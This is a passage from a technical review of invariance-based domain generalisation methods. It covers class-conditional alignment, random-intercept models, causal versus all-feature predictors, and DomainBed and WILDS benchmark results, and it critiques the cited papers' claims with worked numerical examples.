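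This argument requires measuring I(Z;Y) on the same distribution before and after adding an environment, a condition that Nguyen and colleagues do not state. Suppose shape agrees with the label 75% of the time within each class, and label 1 makes up 95% of each of two equally large environments. Shape then carries 0.04 bits about the label in the pooled data. Adding a third environment of the same size, where label 1 makes up 5%, raises this to 0.17 bits because the pooled labels are harder to guess. The problem disappears if label frequencies are the same in every environment.

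Even where the theorem holds, losing label information need not be harmful. In the digits family, a representation trained without reversed environments can keep both shape and colour, which together carry 0.49 bits about the label. Adding a reversed environment rules out colour and leaves 0.19 bits. Accuracy then rises from 10% to 75% in reversed environments, which is the purpose of the method, but falls from 85% to 75% in the others. The loss does harm if the discarded relation would have held in the test environment, and the theorem does not address whether it would.

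Nguyen and colleagues tested directly whether more training environments can hurt. They varied the number from 3 to 17 on a version of the coloured digits, keeping the total number of training examples fixed. The environments differed in how far the digits were rotated and how often colour agreed with the label. In the test environment, the digits were upright and colour was unrelated to the label. Because 25% of the labels were flipped at random, the best achievable accuracy was about 75%.

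| Method | 3 environments | 5 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alignment, weight 1 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 72.0% | 70.4% | 69.4% |
| Correlation alignment, weight 500 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 59.8% |
| Alignment within subsets | 50.8% | 57.1% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 73.5% |

As environments were added, accuracy peaked and then declined, but every method still did much better with 17 environments than with three. The decline from the peak grew from 2.6 percentage points at the smallest penalty weight to 7.9 at the largest. Since these runs used the same data, this is reasonable evidence that strong alignment reduces accuracy more as environments are added.

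The experiment does not isolate the mechanism in the theorem. Correlation alignment matches environments without regard to class, while the theorem concerns matching within classes. The total number of examples was also fixed, so each environment supplied less than a fifth as many with 17 environments as with three. The experiment did not include ordinary training for comparison, so some of the decline may be unrelated to alignment. However, Nguyen and colleagues found elsewhere that an extreme penalty ruins accuracy even when the number of environments is fixed.

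### Independence within subsets

To fix this, they require class-conditional independence only within subsets of environments that share the same predictive features. The subsets are not known in advance, so the router in their mixture of experts selects which environments the penalty matches. The restriction is only partial, because with their settings a pair of environments that an expert does not handle at all still gets a weight of 0.25, compared with a maximum of 0.96.

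Nguyen and colleagues motivate the idea with four environments and two features. The first feature equals the label in environments 1 and 2 and is noise in 3 and 4, and the reverse holds for the second. Given the label, each feature is independent of the environment within the pair where it predicts the label, but not across all four.

This example doesn't show that subsets improve prediction. Suppose the labels and both features take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability. When the features agree, they give the label. When they disagree, either could be right, so a model that can't identify the environment can be right at most 75% of the time. The sum of the two features is already enough for 75% accuracy, and it satisfies class-conditional independence across all four environments. Subsets can do better only if the input also reveals which pair of environments it came from, for example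 because sketches look different from photographs. The router receives no environment label, so it depends on such clues. For an unseen environment, it must also choose experts whose features still predict the label there.

Results on real images are more encouraging. On PACS, the full method scored 90.9%, while a network with the same architecture scored 89.1% without alignment, 87.1% with alignment across all environments and 87.0% with alignment on random subsets. The full method scored only 89.0% without two extra terms that make the router's choices confident and balanced, so selective alignment alone did not improve on no alignment.

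Nguyen and colleagues also trained the method on wildlife photographs from 243 camera locations and scored it out of 100, with every species weighted equally. At unseen locations it scored 33.2, compared with 28.0 and 26.7 for two other mixtures of experts. It also led by about four points at familiar locations, so some of the gain was not specific to new environments. The comparison did not include alignment across all locations.

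### When nobody has recorded the environments

All these methods require a record of which environment each training example came from. Without one, an algorithm can divide the data itself, but the pooled data do not determine which division is right. For example, in a pooled set of digit images, shape might agree with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. Sorting the images by whether colour matches the label produces one group where colour is always right and another where it is always wrong. Shape agrees 75% of the time in both groups, so it looks stable. Sorting by whether shape matches the label instead makes shape look unstable and colour look stable, since colour agrees 85% of the time in both groups.

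Choosing between these divisions requires outside information, such as when or where each image was taken, or an assumption about which feature is spurious. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* makes such an assumption. It trains an ordinary model, then divides the examples so that this model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible. This works on the original coloured digits because the ordinary model relies on colour. If shape were the better predictor in training, the model would rely on shape, and the inferred environments would make shape look spurious.

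## What if the environment carries information that the prediction needs?

Invariance methods look for a relation between input and label that is the same in every environment. That relation may not exist if the environment changes the rule that produces the label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays at hospitals with different diagnostic criteria, where two patients with identical X-rays can receive different labels. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of food stamps in the United States, where eligibility rules differ between states, so the same household might qualify in one state but not in another.

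### Why predictive invariance becomes impossible

Suppose every X-ray shows lung damage of level 1, 2 or 3, and the three levels are equally common at two hospitals of the same size. Hospital A diagnoses pneumonia at levels 2 and 3, and hospital B only at level 3. Predictive invariance, Y ⟂ E | Z, requires each value of the representation Z to imply the same probability of a diagnosis at both hospitals.

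A representation that records the level fails, because level 2 always leads to a diagnosis at A and never at B. Merging level 2 with level 1 doesn't help, because half of the merged group is diagnosed at A and none of it at B. Even a constant representation fails, because A diagnoses two thirds of its patients and B one third.

The same argument works for any inputs that have the same distribution at both hospitals, if A is at least as likely as B to diagnose each X-ray and more likely to diagnose some. The probability of a diagnosis given Z = z is an average over the X-rays that Φ maps to z, with the same weights at both hospitals. So for any Φ, A's average is at least as high as B's for every z, and higher for some z.

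Invariance is still possible in special cases. If the X-ray reveals which hospital took it, a representation that keeps everything satisfies the condition, but it does not help at a new hospital. The differences between hospitals can also cancel, for example if hospital A is stricter than hospital B with older patients and less strict with younger ones. A representation that merges the two age groups might then be invariant, but it would discard the patient's age, which both hospitals' rules depend on.

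### Modelling the effect and averaging it out

Slavutsky and Blei keep the environment's effect in the model during training. For a yes-or-no label, their *random-intercept model* is

P(Y = 1 | x, γₑ) = s(g(x) + γₑ), with γₑ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here s(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns a score into a probability. The score g(x) is a weighted sum of the features in Φ(x), which a neural network computes, and g is the same function at every hospital. The intercept γₑ shifts every patient's score at hospital e by the same amount, so a hospital with strict criteria has a negative intercept.

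Training chooses the network and σ to maximise

Σₑ log ∫ [ Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, γ) ] · N(γ; 0, σ²) dγ

The product covers all the patients at one hospital, and it is inside the integral because they share one intercept. If a hospital diagnoses more patients than expected from their X-rays, the model can fit the excess with the intercept. An ordinary network might instead fit it using something in the images, such as a mark left by the hospital's scanner.

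The intercept of a new hospital is unknown, so the model averages its prediction over the fitted distribution of intercepts. Suppose an X-ray has a score of 1 and σ = 2. The probability of a diagnosis is 73% at a hospital with an intercept of zero, but 65% after averaging, because the new hospital's criteria are uncertain. With two labels, averaging never moves a probability across 50%, so it can improve the probabilities without changing the decisions. Any gain in accuracy has to come from learning a better score during training.

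The model assumes that environments differ only by a constant shift in the score and that the inputs are independent of the intercept. Both assumptions are strong, and the second would fail if hospitals with lenient criteria also tended to see sicker patients.

### Which part of the risk can a model reduce?

Slavutsky and Blei measure risk as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true label probabilities in each environment to the model's prediction, over environments from the same population as the training ones. They split it into parts that amount to

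average risk = I(Y;E | X) + I(Y;X | Z) + average KL( P(Y | Z) ‖ prediction )

The term I(Y;E | X) is the information about the label that the environment adds beyond the full input. No model can reduce this term without knowing the environment. I(Y;X | Z) is the label information that the representation discards, and the last term is the error of the classifier that uses the representation.

For the two hospitals, the irreducible part is 0.33 bits, because a third of patients have level 2 damage and their diagnosis depends entirely on the hospital. The other quantities depend on the representation:

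| What the representation keeps | Label information discarded, in bits | Violation of predictive invariance, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The level of damage | 0 | 0.33 |
| Only whether the level is 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.08 |

The representation that keeps no information comes closest to predictive invariance. The one that records the level of damage violates this condition most, but it allows the lowest average risk.

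The split also shows that the best possible prediction is P(Y | X), averaged over all environments. Ordinary cross-entropy training approaches this prediction when there are many representative training environments. The random-intercept model can therefore do better only when environments or examples are limited and its assumptions are roughly right.

### Results for the random-intercept model

In simulations with a numerical label and 50 training environments, the random-intercept model had an average risk close to the theoretical minimum and lower than ordinary training, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and risk extrapolation (REx). Its average risk was still lower than theirs when the environment's effect also depended on the input, which the model does not account for.

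Slavutsky and Blei also built a version of the coloured digits in which the label depends on whether the digit is even or odd. In one variant the label also depends on colour, and one colour raises the probability of label 1 by 10 to 20 percentage points in the training environments and lowers it by as much in some test environments. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment. Slavutsky and Blei conclude that the model keeps useful information about colour, but accuracy can't show this here, because the most accurate rule always ignores colour. Whatever its colour, an even digit has label 1 with a probability of at least 55%, and an odd digit has it with a probability of at most 45%.

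The molecular data come from laboratory tests (assays) that record whether a molecule is active. Each environment is a group of molecules with the same core structure. The table shows accuracy on unseen groups, with the spread over repeated runs. CLOvE penalises poor calibration in each training environment.

| Assay | Ordinary training | IRM | REx | CLOvE | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
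| 588342 | 0.810 ± 0.188 | 0.862 ± 0.070 | 0.806 ± 0.163 | 0.884 ± 0.031 | 0.908 ± 0.007 |
| 686979 | 0.790 ± 0.036 | 0.721 ± 0.151 | 0.721 ± 0.158 | 0.732 ± 0.092 | 0.828 ± 0.000 |
| 504332 | 0.649 ± 0.252 | 0.653 ± 0.186 | 0.663 ± 0.231 | 0.728 ± 0.219 | 0.866 ± 0.000 |
| 686978 | 0.654 ± 0.204 | 0.727 ± 0.030 | 0.693 ± 0.079 | 0.725 ± 0.045 | 0.771 ± 0.002 |

The random-intercept model has the highest accuracy on all four assays, but many of the differences are smaller than the spread of the other methods. Its own spread is suspiciously small. A model that labelled every molecule "inactive" would have no spread, but the comparison does not include such a model. If 82.8% of the test molecules in assay 686979 are inactive, giving every molecule a 17.2% chance of being active would match the random-intercept model's accuracy with a lower cross-entropy loss (0.46 against 0.51). The same calculation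 gives a lower loss on the other three assays too. The random-intercept model may therefore have learned little about the molecules beyond how rarely they are active.

The last test was to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy and the lowest loss on images from hospitals not seen in training. All methods used the same small network with two convolutional layers, so the result may not carry over to larger networks.

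Another response to changing label rules is to estimate which rule a new environment follows. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate classifier for each training environment. It then compares the style (general appearance) of unlabelled images from the new environment with that of each training environment, and gives more weight to the classifiers from similar ones. This assumes that environments that look alike have similar label rules. That assumption might hold for wildlife photographs from two forests, but not for two hospitals whose X-rays look the same but are labelled by different criteria.

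### Average risk and worst-case risk

Slavutsky and Blei aim for a low average risk, whereas researchers usually justify invariance methods by their risk in the worst environment. The two criteria can rank the same predictors in opposite orders.

An example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, has two causes of a disease, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄:

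Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise
X₃ = Y + noise + t
X₄ = Y + noise

Each noise term has variance 1. The shift t is zero in training but may be nonzero in a new environment, for instance because one symptom looks different on another skin tone. The best rule in training averages the three estimates of Y, which are X₁ + X₂, X₃ and X₄. Its squared error in a new environment is 1/3 + t²/9. An invariant rule leaves out X₃ and averages the other two, so its error is 1/2 whatever t is.

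Now suppose that t = 0 in 90% of environments and t = 3 in the other 10%:

| Rule | Error when t = 0 | Error when t = 3 | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Without X₃ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule that uses all features is better on average, but the invariant rule is better in the worst case. The invariant rule would be better on average only if more than one environment in six had the large shift. A hospital network that wants to minimise its total errors might reasonably use all features, while a regulator who wants every hospital to be safe might choose the invariant rule.

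### Do causal features generalise better in practice?

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models restricted to causes of the label cope better with new environments. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task they drew on published research to define nested sets of features:

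- *Causal* features almost certainly influence the label, and the label is unlikely to influence them.
- *Arguably causal* features include the causal ones, plus those that plausibly influence the label or for which influence may run both ways.
- *All* features include everything in the dataset, such as effects of the label.

Education and former smoking counted as causes of diabetes. Obesity counted as arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can lead to weight gain, and high blood pressure counted as an effect. Of the 25 features, 4 counted as causal and 17 as arguably causal.

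They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and chose among them using only data from the training environments. On all 16 tasks, models with all features had the best accuracy in both familiar and new environments, up to statistical error. On seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less in new environments than that of models with only causal features. Adding features that are effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments on all five tasks where such effects had been identified. On the eight tasks with enough training environments to run IRM, REx and similar methods, none of these methods improved on standard models with the arguably causal features.

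The one odd result came from predicting whether a student answers a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests raised accuracy in new environments, although that skill clearly affects whether the student answers correctly.

Many of the causal sets were very small. The two hospital tasks with the most data had 5 causal features out of 7,491, and on seven of the 16 tasks models with causal features mostly predicted the more common label. Reddy and colleagues later used the same groups of features on datasets from the same benchmark and found these average accuracies in new environments:

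| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For decision trees, nearly all the improvement came from adding the arguably causal features, many of which may well be real causes. The neural network and REx did slightly worse with all features than with the arguably causal ones. These results are evidence against using only the few features known to be causes, but much weaker evidence against using a complete set of causes. The low figures for IRM and REx may be partly due to the hyperparameters, since each result is an average over five random choices of them.

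### Why might all features do better?

Nastl and Hardt argue that the assumptions behind the theory of causal prediction rarely hold in ordinary tabular data, though they do not dispute the theory itself. They suggest an explanation for their results: if environments differ only in how common each input is, the best predictor in one environment is also the best in the others, and a flexible model with all the features can come close to that predictor.

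In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the chosen features did not behave as the theory requires. In three datasets where causal features did especially badly, many features classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, had a relation to the outcome that changed considerably between environments, while many non-causal features had a stable one. Either some features were misclassified or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the outcome.

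They also simulated a label of the form

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r contains the features they call non-causal. With s = 1 in both training and test data, a regression on all features did better. When s changed to −1 in the test data, a regression on x alone did better. If x and r are independent with mean zero, the turning point is s = 1/2. The relation with r therefore has to lose more than half its strength before discarding r pays off, and a mild weakening is not enough.

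Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden variables that influence both the features and the label. A state's economic policy, for instance, may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. Features that do not cause the label can then improve prediction because they carry information about the hidden variable. In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data showed Y falling as X rises. IRM and REx also gave the wrong direction. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as their mean, corrected it.

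This explanation is plausible, but some of the support for it is faulty. Reddy and colleagues estimate I(Y;E | X), which measures how much the label rule changes between environments, at about 2 on seven of eight datasets. That is impossible for a yes-or-no label, which contains at most one bit of information. Their other estimates, combined with the identity I(X;E) + I(Y;E | X) = I(Y;E) + I(X;E | Y), imply a value of only about 0.05 for the food stamps dataset. Their proof that a model should learn environment-specific relations also relies on two inequalities that, by the same identity, can both hold only if they are equalities.

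### How much do a few labelled target examples help?

A developer often has a few labelled examples from the new environment, and could use them to choose between an invariant model and one that uses all features. Kostin and colleagues analyse this choice for linear regression. They start with a list of feature sets that might be invariant, train one model on each using plentiful source data, and use n labelled target examples to choose among the models. The length of the list depends on how much the developer knows about the causal structure.

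Their procedure splits the target examples into two halves:

1. On one half, fit a model using target data alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its estimation error could explain. If no candidate is left, return the target-only model.
2. On the other half, combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, and discard those whose predictions are too far from it. Repeat until no more candidates drop out, then return the average. If a round would discard them all, return the candidate closest to the average.

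Comparison with the target-only model prevents the procedure from doing much worse than ignoring the source data altogether. With enough source data and a low error for the best candidate, the procedure matches that candidate if the others have a target risk that is higher by at least about

log(number of candidates) / n

Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target examples can require a gap of about the square root of this quantity. With eight candidates and 100 examples, ignoring constants, the required gap rises from 0.02 to 0.14.

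Kostin and colleagues also prove that if two candidates differ in target risk by Δ and there are fewer than about 1/Δ target examples, no method can guarantee an error within Δ/8 of the best possible, even with unlimited source data. The proof covers two candidates, and whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists remains open. When Δ is too small to detect, choosing the wrong candidate does little harm, because it raises the target risk by only Δ.

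### Why large shifts favour invariance

In the example with two symptoms, the size of the shift determines both which rule is better and how easily a developer can find out:

| Shift t | Error with all features | Error without X₃ | Gap | Target examples needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 18 |
| 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No number is enough |
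| 2 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.6 |

Leaving out X₃ raises the prediction error by a fixed amount, because X₃ contains useful information about the disease. Keeping it adds an error that grows with the square of the shift, so keeping it is better only when the shift is below about 1.22. Kostin and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for linear causal models generally when environments differ by additive shifts. Apart from exceptional coincidences, the risk of a non-invariant rule grows with t², while that of an invariant rule stays constant. Large shifts therefore make invariant rules both better and easier to identify, but the procedure always needs a minimum number of examples, which grows with the number of features.

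Finding the invariant rule from source data alone can be harder than the table suggests. Suppose the source environments differ only in X₁, while X₁, X₂ and X₃ all shift in the target. Every feature set that includes X₁ then looks invariant. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the feature these sets share, X₁. This is a true cause, but a rule based on it alone has an error of 2 + t², which is worse than the error from using all features. IRM and REx keep all four features, because the best rule that uses them is the same in every source environment. The opposite problem can occur in real data. In a gene-expression dataset with many unmeasured influences, no feature set passed the invariance test, so Kostin and colleagues had to use all 512 possible sets as candidates.

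### Methods that assume bounded shifts

A developer who expects moderate shifts can reduce the weight of X₃ instead of discarding it. A rule that gives weight 0.4 to X₁ + X₂, 0.4 to X₄ and 0.2 to X₃ has an error of 0.36 + 0.04t². At t = 1 this is 0.40, compared with 0.44 when all features have equal weight and 0.50 without X₃. This rule has the lowest error of the three for shifts between about 0.6 and 1.9.

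Several methods look for compromises of this kind by minimising the worst error over shifts up to a chosen size. The best known is *anchor regression*. When the recorded variable is the environment, it minimises the squared error within environments plus γ times the squared average error of each environment. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression, and larger values protect against larger shifts of the kind seen between the training environments. A related method, the *stable blanket*, uses knowledge of which variables shift instead of a bound on how far they shift. It removes only the effects of the label that shift and any variables that those effects influence, so in the example it keeps X₄ as well as both causes.

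## Do these methods beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

On the standard image benchmarks, well-tuned ordinary training usually does about as well as the invariance methods or better when every method uses the same network and the same rule for choosing its settings. The clearest exceptions are datasets in which a spurious feature's correlation with the label reverses between training and test, and few benchmarks include such a dataset.

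### How a benchmark measures generalisation

Researchers usually test these methods on an environment left out of training. With PACS, for example, they train on three of the four image styles, test on the fourth, repeat this for each style and average the four accuracies.

Every method also has hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ. In ordinary machine learning, a developer picks the values that do best on held-out data resembling the test data. In domain generalisation no such data exist. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of choosing:

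1. **Training-environment validation.** Set aside 20% of each training environment, and choose the settings with the highest accuracy on this pooled data.
2. **Leave-one-out validation.** Hold out each training environment in turn, train on the others, and choose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the held-out environments. Then retrain on all of them.
3. **Oracle validation.** Choose the settings with the highest accuracy on data from the test environment. A developer could not do this in practice, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to compare methods. They include it to show what better selection might achieve, and limit each method to 20 attempts.

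Validation on the training environments can reject the invariant model in favour of one that relies on a spurious feature. In the coloured digits, colour predicts the label more accurately than shape does on the pooled training environments, so if one value of λ produces the shape rule and another produces the colour rule, validation selects the colour rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters.

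### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed, first released in 2020, put nine methods through the same test on seven datasets. Two were the coloured digits and a set of rotated digits. The others were PACS, VLCS (photographs from four collections), Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles), Terra Incognita (wild animals at four camera locations) and DomainNet (objects in six styles). For each method and test environment they tried 20 random settings, and they repeated the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. These are the average accuracies over all seven datasets for ordinary training and the five invariance methods:

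| Method | Training-environment validation | Leave-one-out validation | Oracle validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Correlation alignment (CORAL) | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Adversary | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Adversary within classes | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |

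No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, however the settings were chosen. But that choice affected the ranking of the methods, with IRM last of the six under training-environment validation and second under oracle validation.

The coloured digits account for IRM's rise. With oracle validation, IRM scored 70.2% on them and ordinary training 58.5%. Without that dataset, ordinary training again has the higher average, 70.7% to 69.0%. With training-environment validation, every method scored about 52% on the coloured digits, close to the 53% expected from averaging 75%, 75% and 10% across the three test environments. The network gets about 75% when the test environment is one of the two where colour usually matches the label, because the training data then include the reversed environment, so colour is a poor guide and the network learns shape. When the reversed environment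 is the test, the network learns colour and gets about 10%.

With leave-one-out validation, ordinary training scored even lower there, at 34.2%. This is probably because only two environments remain for training, so each trial network learns from just one. If the other environment has the opposite relation between colour and label, a network that learned well scores below chance on it, so the procedure favours settings with which the network learns almost nothing.

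Ordinary training also scored higher in DomainBed than in earlier papers. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7%, while the best previously published result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz listed was 84.5%. They credit a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and note that other methods might also gain from these improvements. In the version of the paper published in 2021, they list a competitor with 87.8% on PACS and claim that ordinary training leads only on the average over datasets.

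WILDS, a benchmark collection from 2021, uses distribution shifts that arise in real applications. Its Camelyon17 dataset contains tissue images from five medical centres with different staining and equipment, and its iWildCam dataset contains wildlife photographs from 323 camera sites (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*). WILDS also supplies validation data from outside the training environments, so researchers can choose a method's settings on new environments without using the test set.

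Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, found that the poor results had different causes on different datasets. On the coloured digits, most methods made the representation invariant across the training environments, but the invariance did not extend to the test environment. On Camelyon17, invariance made the representation of unseen hospitals less useful. A stronger penalty might not help with either problem.

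### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary training is still the standard to beat. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, a benchmark study from May 2026, calls the DomainBed result a "pivotal finding" and builds its own comparison around it. Nguyen and colleagues published a new set of DomainBed scores in June 2026, using training-environment validation and the same type of network as in 2020, a ResNet-50. The table gives the averages over the four datasets that both studies used:

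| Method | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.4% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| MMD | 60.4% | 51.1% |
| Adversary | 59.2% | 52.2% |
| IRM | 58.7% | 52.2% |

The gap between ordinary training and three of the invariance methods grew from less than two points to about eight between the two studies. MMD's score on DomainNet, for example, fell from 39.4% to 20.5%. The methods had not changed, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers implemented and tuned them. These methods did not beat ordinary training by a meaningful margin in either study, but the 2026 scores are weak evidence that they are much worse.

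Some newer methods do better. Fishr, a successor to IRM that compares the gradients of the loss between environments, averaged 60.8%. SAGM, which looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss, averaged 61.9%. Ordinary training also averaged 61.9% when a small transformer replaced the ResNet-50, so changing the architecture helped as much as SAGM did. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, which matches environments only within subsets, reached 66.2% with that transformer.

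**Weight averaging.** A network's parameters keep moving during training. Weight averaging saves them at many steps and uses their mean:

θ_average = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_T) / T

Weight averaging needs no environment labels and no independence condition. According to Vuong and colleagues, SWAD, its best-known version, beats both ordinary training and conventional invariance methods by a large margin. They suggest that averaging helps a representation keep all the information about the stable features, which strong matching across environments can destroy.

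HyperAI's leaderboard for Terra Incognita, *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita*, allows one fairly direct comparison, between the method GMDG with and without SWAD. Using the same large network, GMDG scores 60.7% without SWAD and 65% with it. The highest entry, at 69.6%, includes CORAL, but it also uses a different network and another method, so the score does not show how much CORAL contributed.

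The biggest gains on PACS come from better starting features. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) tested ordinary linear classifiers on the frozen features of models pretrained on very large image collections, including the CLIP family, which learns to match images with their captions, and the DINOv2 family, which learns from images alone.

| Frozen model | Average accuracy on PACS |
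|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% |
| CLIP, base | 95.0% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% |
| CLIP, large | 98.6% |

The large CLIP model misclassifies only 1.4% of images, so any other method has little left to correct. The paper's own method, which uses information about the environment instead of removing it, improved most of the smaller models but added little to the largest ones.

Pretrained models have more room to improve on other benchmarks. In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025), CLIP averaged 62.5% over five datasets without any training on them. Training models on the source environments and merging them raised the average to 70.9%. Further training can therefore still help after pretraining, but the improvement again came from combining models.

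*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that enforcing invariance on CLIP's whole image encoder can make the model lose useful features from pretraining. Its method instead encourages the encoder to keep information about the environment and enforces invariance only near the final decision. On the most unusual test datasets, every method that retrained all of CLIP did worse than unmodified CLIP. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also tries to preserve what pretraining provides. It reports that a pretrained model scatters images of the same class but keeps those from the training and test environments connected, and that ordinary fine-tuning loses this connection. Its method keeps the new representation close to the pretrained one, and the paper reports that it beats earlier methods on five benchmarks without using environment labels.

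### What happens as the penalty rises?

Comparing finished methods mixes the effect of invariance with everything else that differs between them. Nguyen and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they changed only the weight λ of a class-conditional penalty on one split of PACS. They measured the remaining distance between environments within each class, the accuracy of a domain probe, and accuracy on the style they had held out:

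| Penalty weight λ | Distance within classes | Domain probe | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.055 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.026 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.021 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

A probe guessing at random among the three training styles would be right about 33% of the time, so the largest penalty removed nearly all the style information that the probe could detect. It also removed nearly all the information about class, since the accuracy of 16.1% is close to the 14% expected from guessing among PACS's seven classes. The network had probably found the trivial solution of giving almost every image the same representation. The independence condition does not require this, so the collapse shows only that a strong penalty can make training fail, and useful invariant representations of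 these images may still exist.

The best result came at λ = 0.01, where the representation was still far from independent of the environment: the probe identified the style 89.5% of the time. Accuracy also didn't follow the distance between environments. Raising λ from 0 to 0.001 halved that distance but left accuracy unchanged, while raising it to 0.01 barely reduced the distance further but produced the whole gain in accuracy. The small penalty may have helped in some other way, for instance by acting as general regularisation.

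The gain from 89.2% to 91.7% may be due to chance. Every accuracy in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 409, which suggests that the test used 409 images. The gain would then be only ten images, and a single accuracy near 90% on that many images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The fall to 16.1% would be about 300 images, far too many to be due to chance. This one split therefore shows that too large a penalty severely reduces accuracy, but not that a small one helps or that 0.01 is the right amount for another dataset.

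### Do the benchmarks contain spurious features that reverse?

Invariance methods give up training accuracy to avoid relying on spurious features. This has no benefit if those features still predict the label in the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every DomainBed dataset except the coloured digits, the environment changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls this *diversity shift* and classes PACS and VLCS as examples of it. The paper uses *correlation shift* for cases where the relation between a feature and the label changes. *Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism, and adds that the coloured digits are too simple to represent the complex backgrounds in real photographs.

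On many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in new ones, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove that a benchmark able to show whether a model relies on spurious features should not have a strong pattern of this kind. Benchmarks can therefore be tested by checking for the pattern.

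The coloured digits illustrate why. Take a model that predicts from colour with probability q and from shape otherwise. If colour agrees with the label at rate p in the test environment, its accuracies are

training: 0.75 + 0.10q
test: 0.75 + (p − 0.75)q

| | Shape only, q = 0 | Half and half, q = 0.5 | Colour only, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| Test, colour agrees 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 80% |
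| Test, colour agrees 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Test, colour agrees 10% | 75% | 42.5% | 10% |

Colour is spurious in all three test environments, because its relation to the label has changed. But when colour still agrees with the label 80% of the time, relying on it raises both accuracies, so ordinary training should score higher. A model that ignores colour has the advantage only when p, the rate at which colour agrees with the label, falls below 75%, the accuracy of shape. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a similar general condition, that the spurious relation must reverse or become sufficiently weak.

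Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes the kind of case that such datasets miss. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube does well on similar data but misses untreated patients. The article also reports the researchers' advice against averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide the few that matter. DomainBed's averages have this problem, since IRM shows almost no advantage on six datasets and a large advantage on one.

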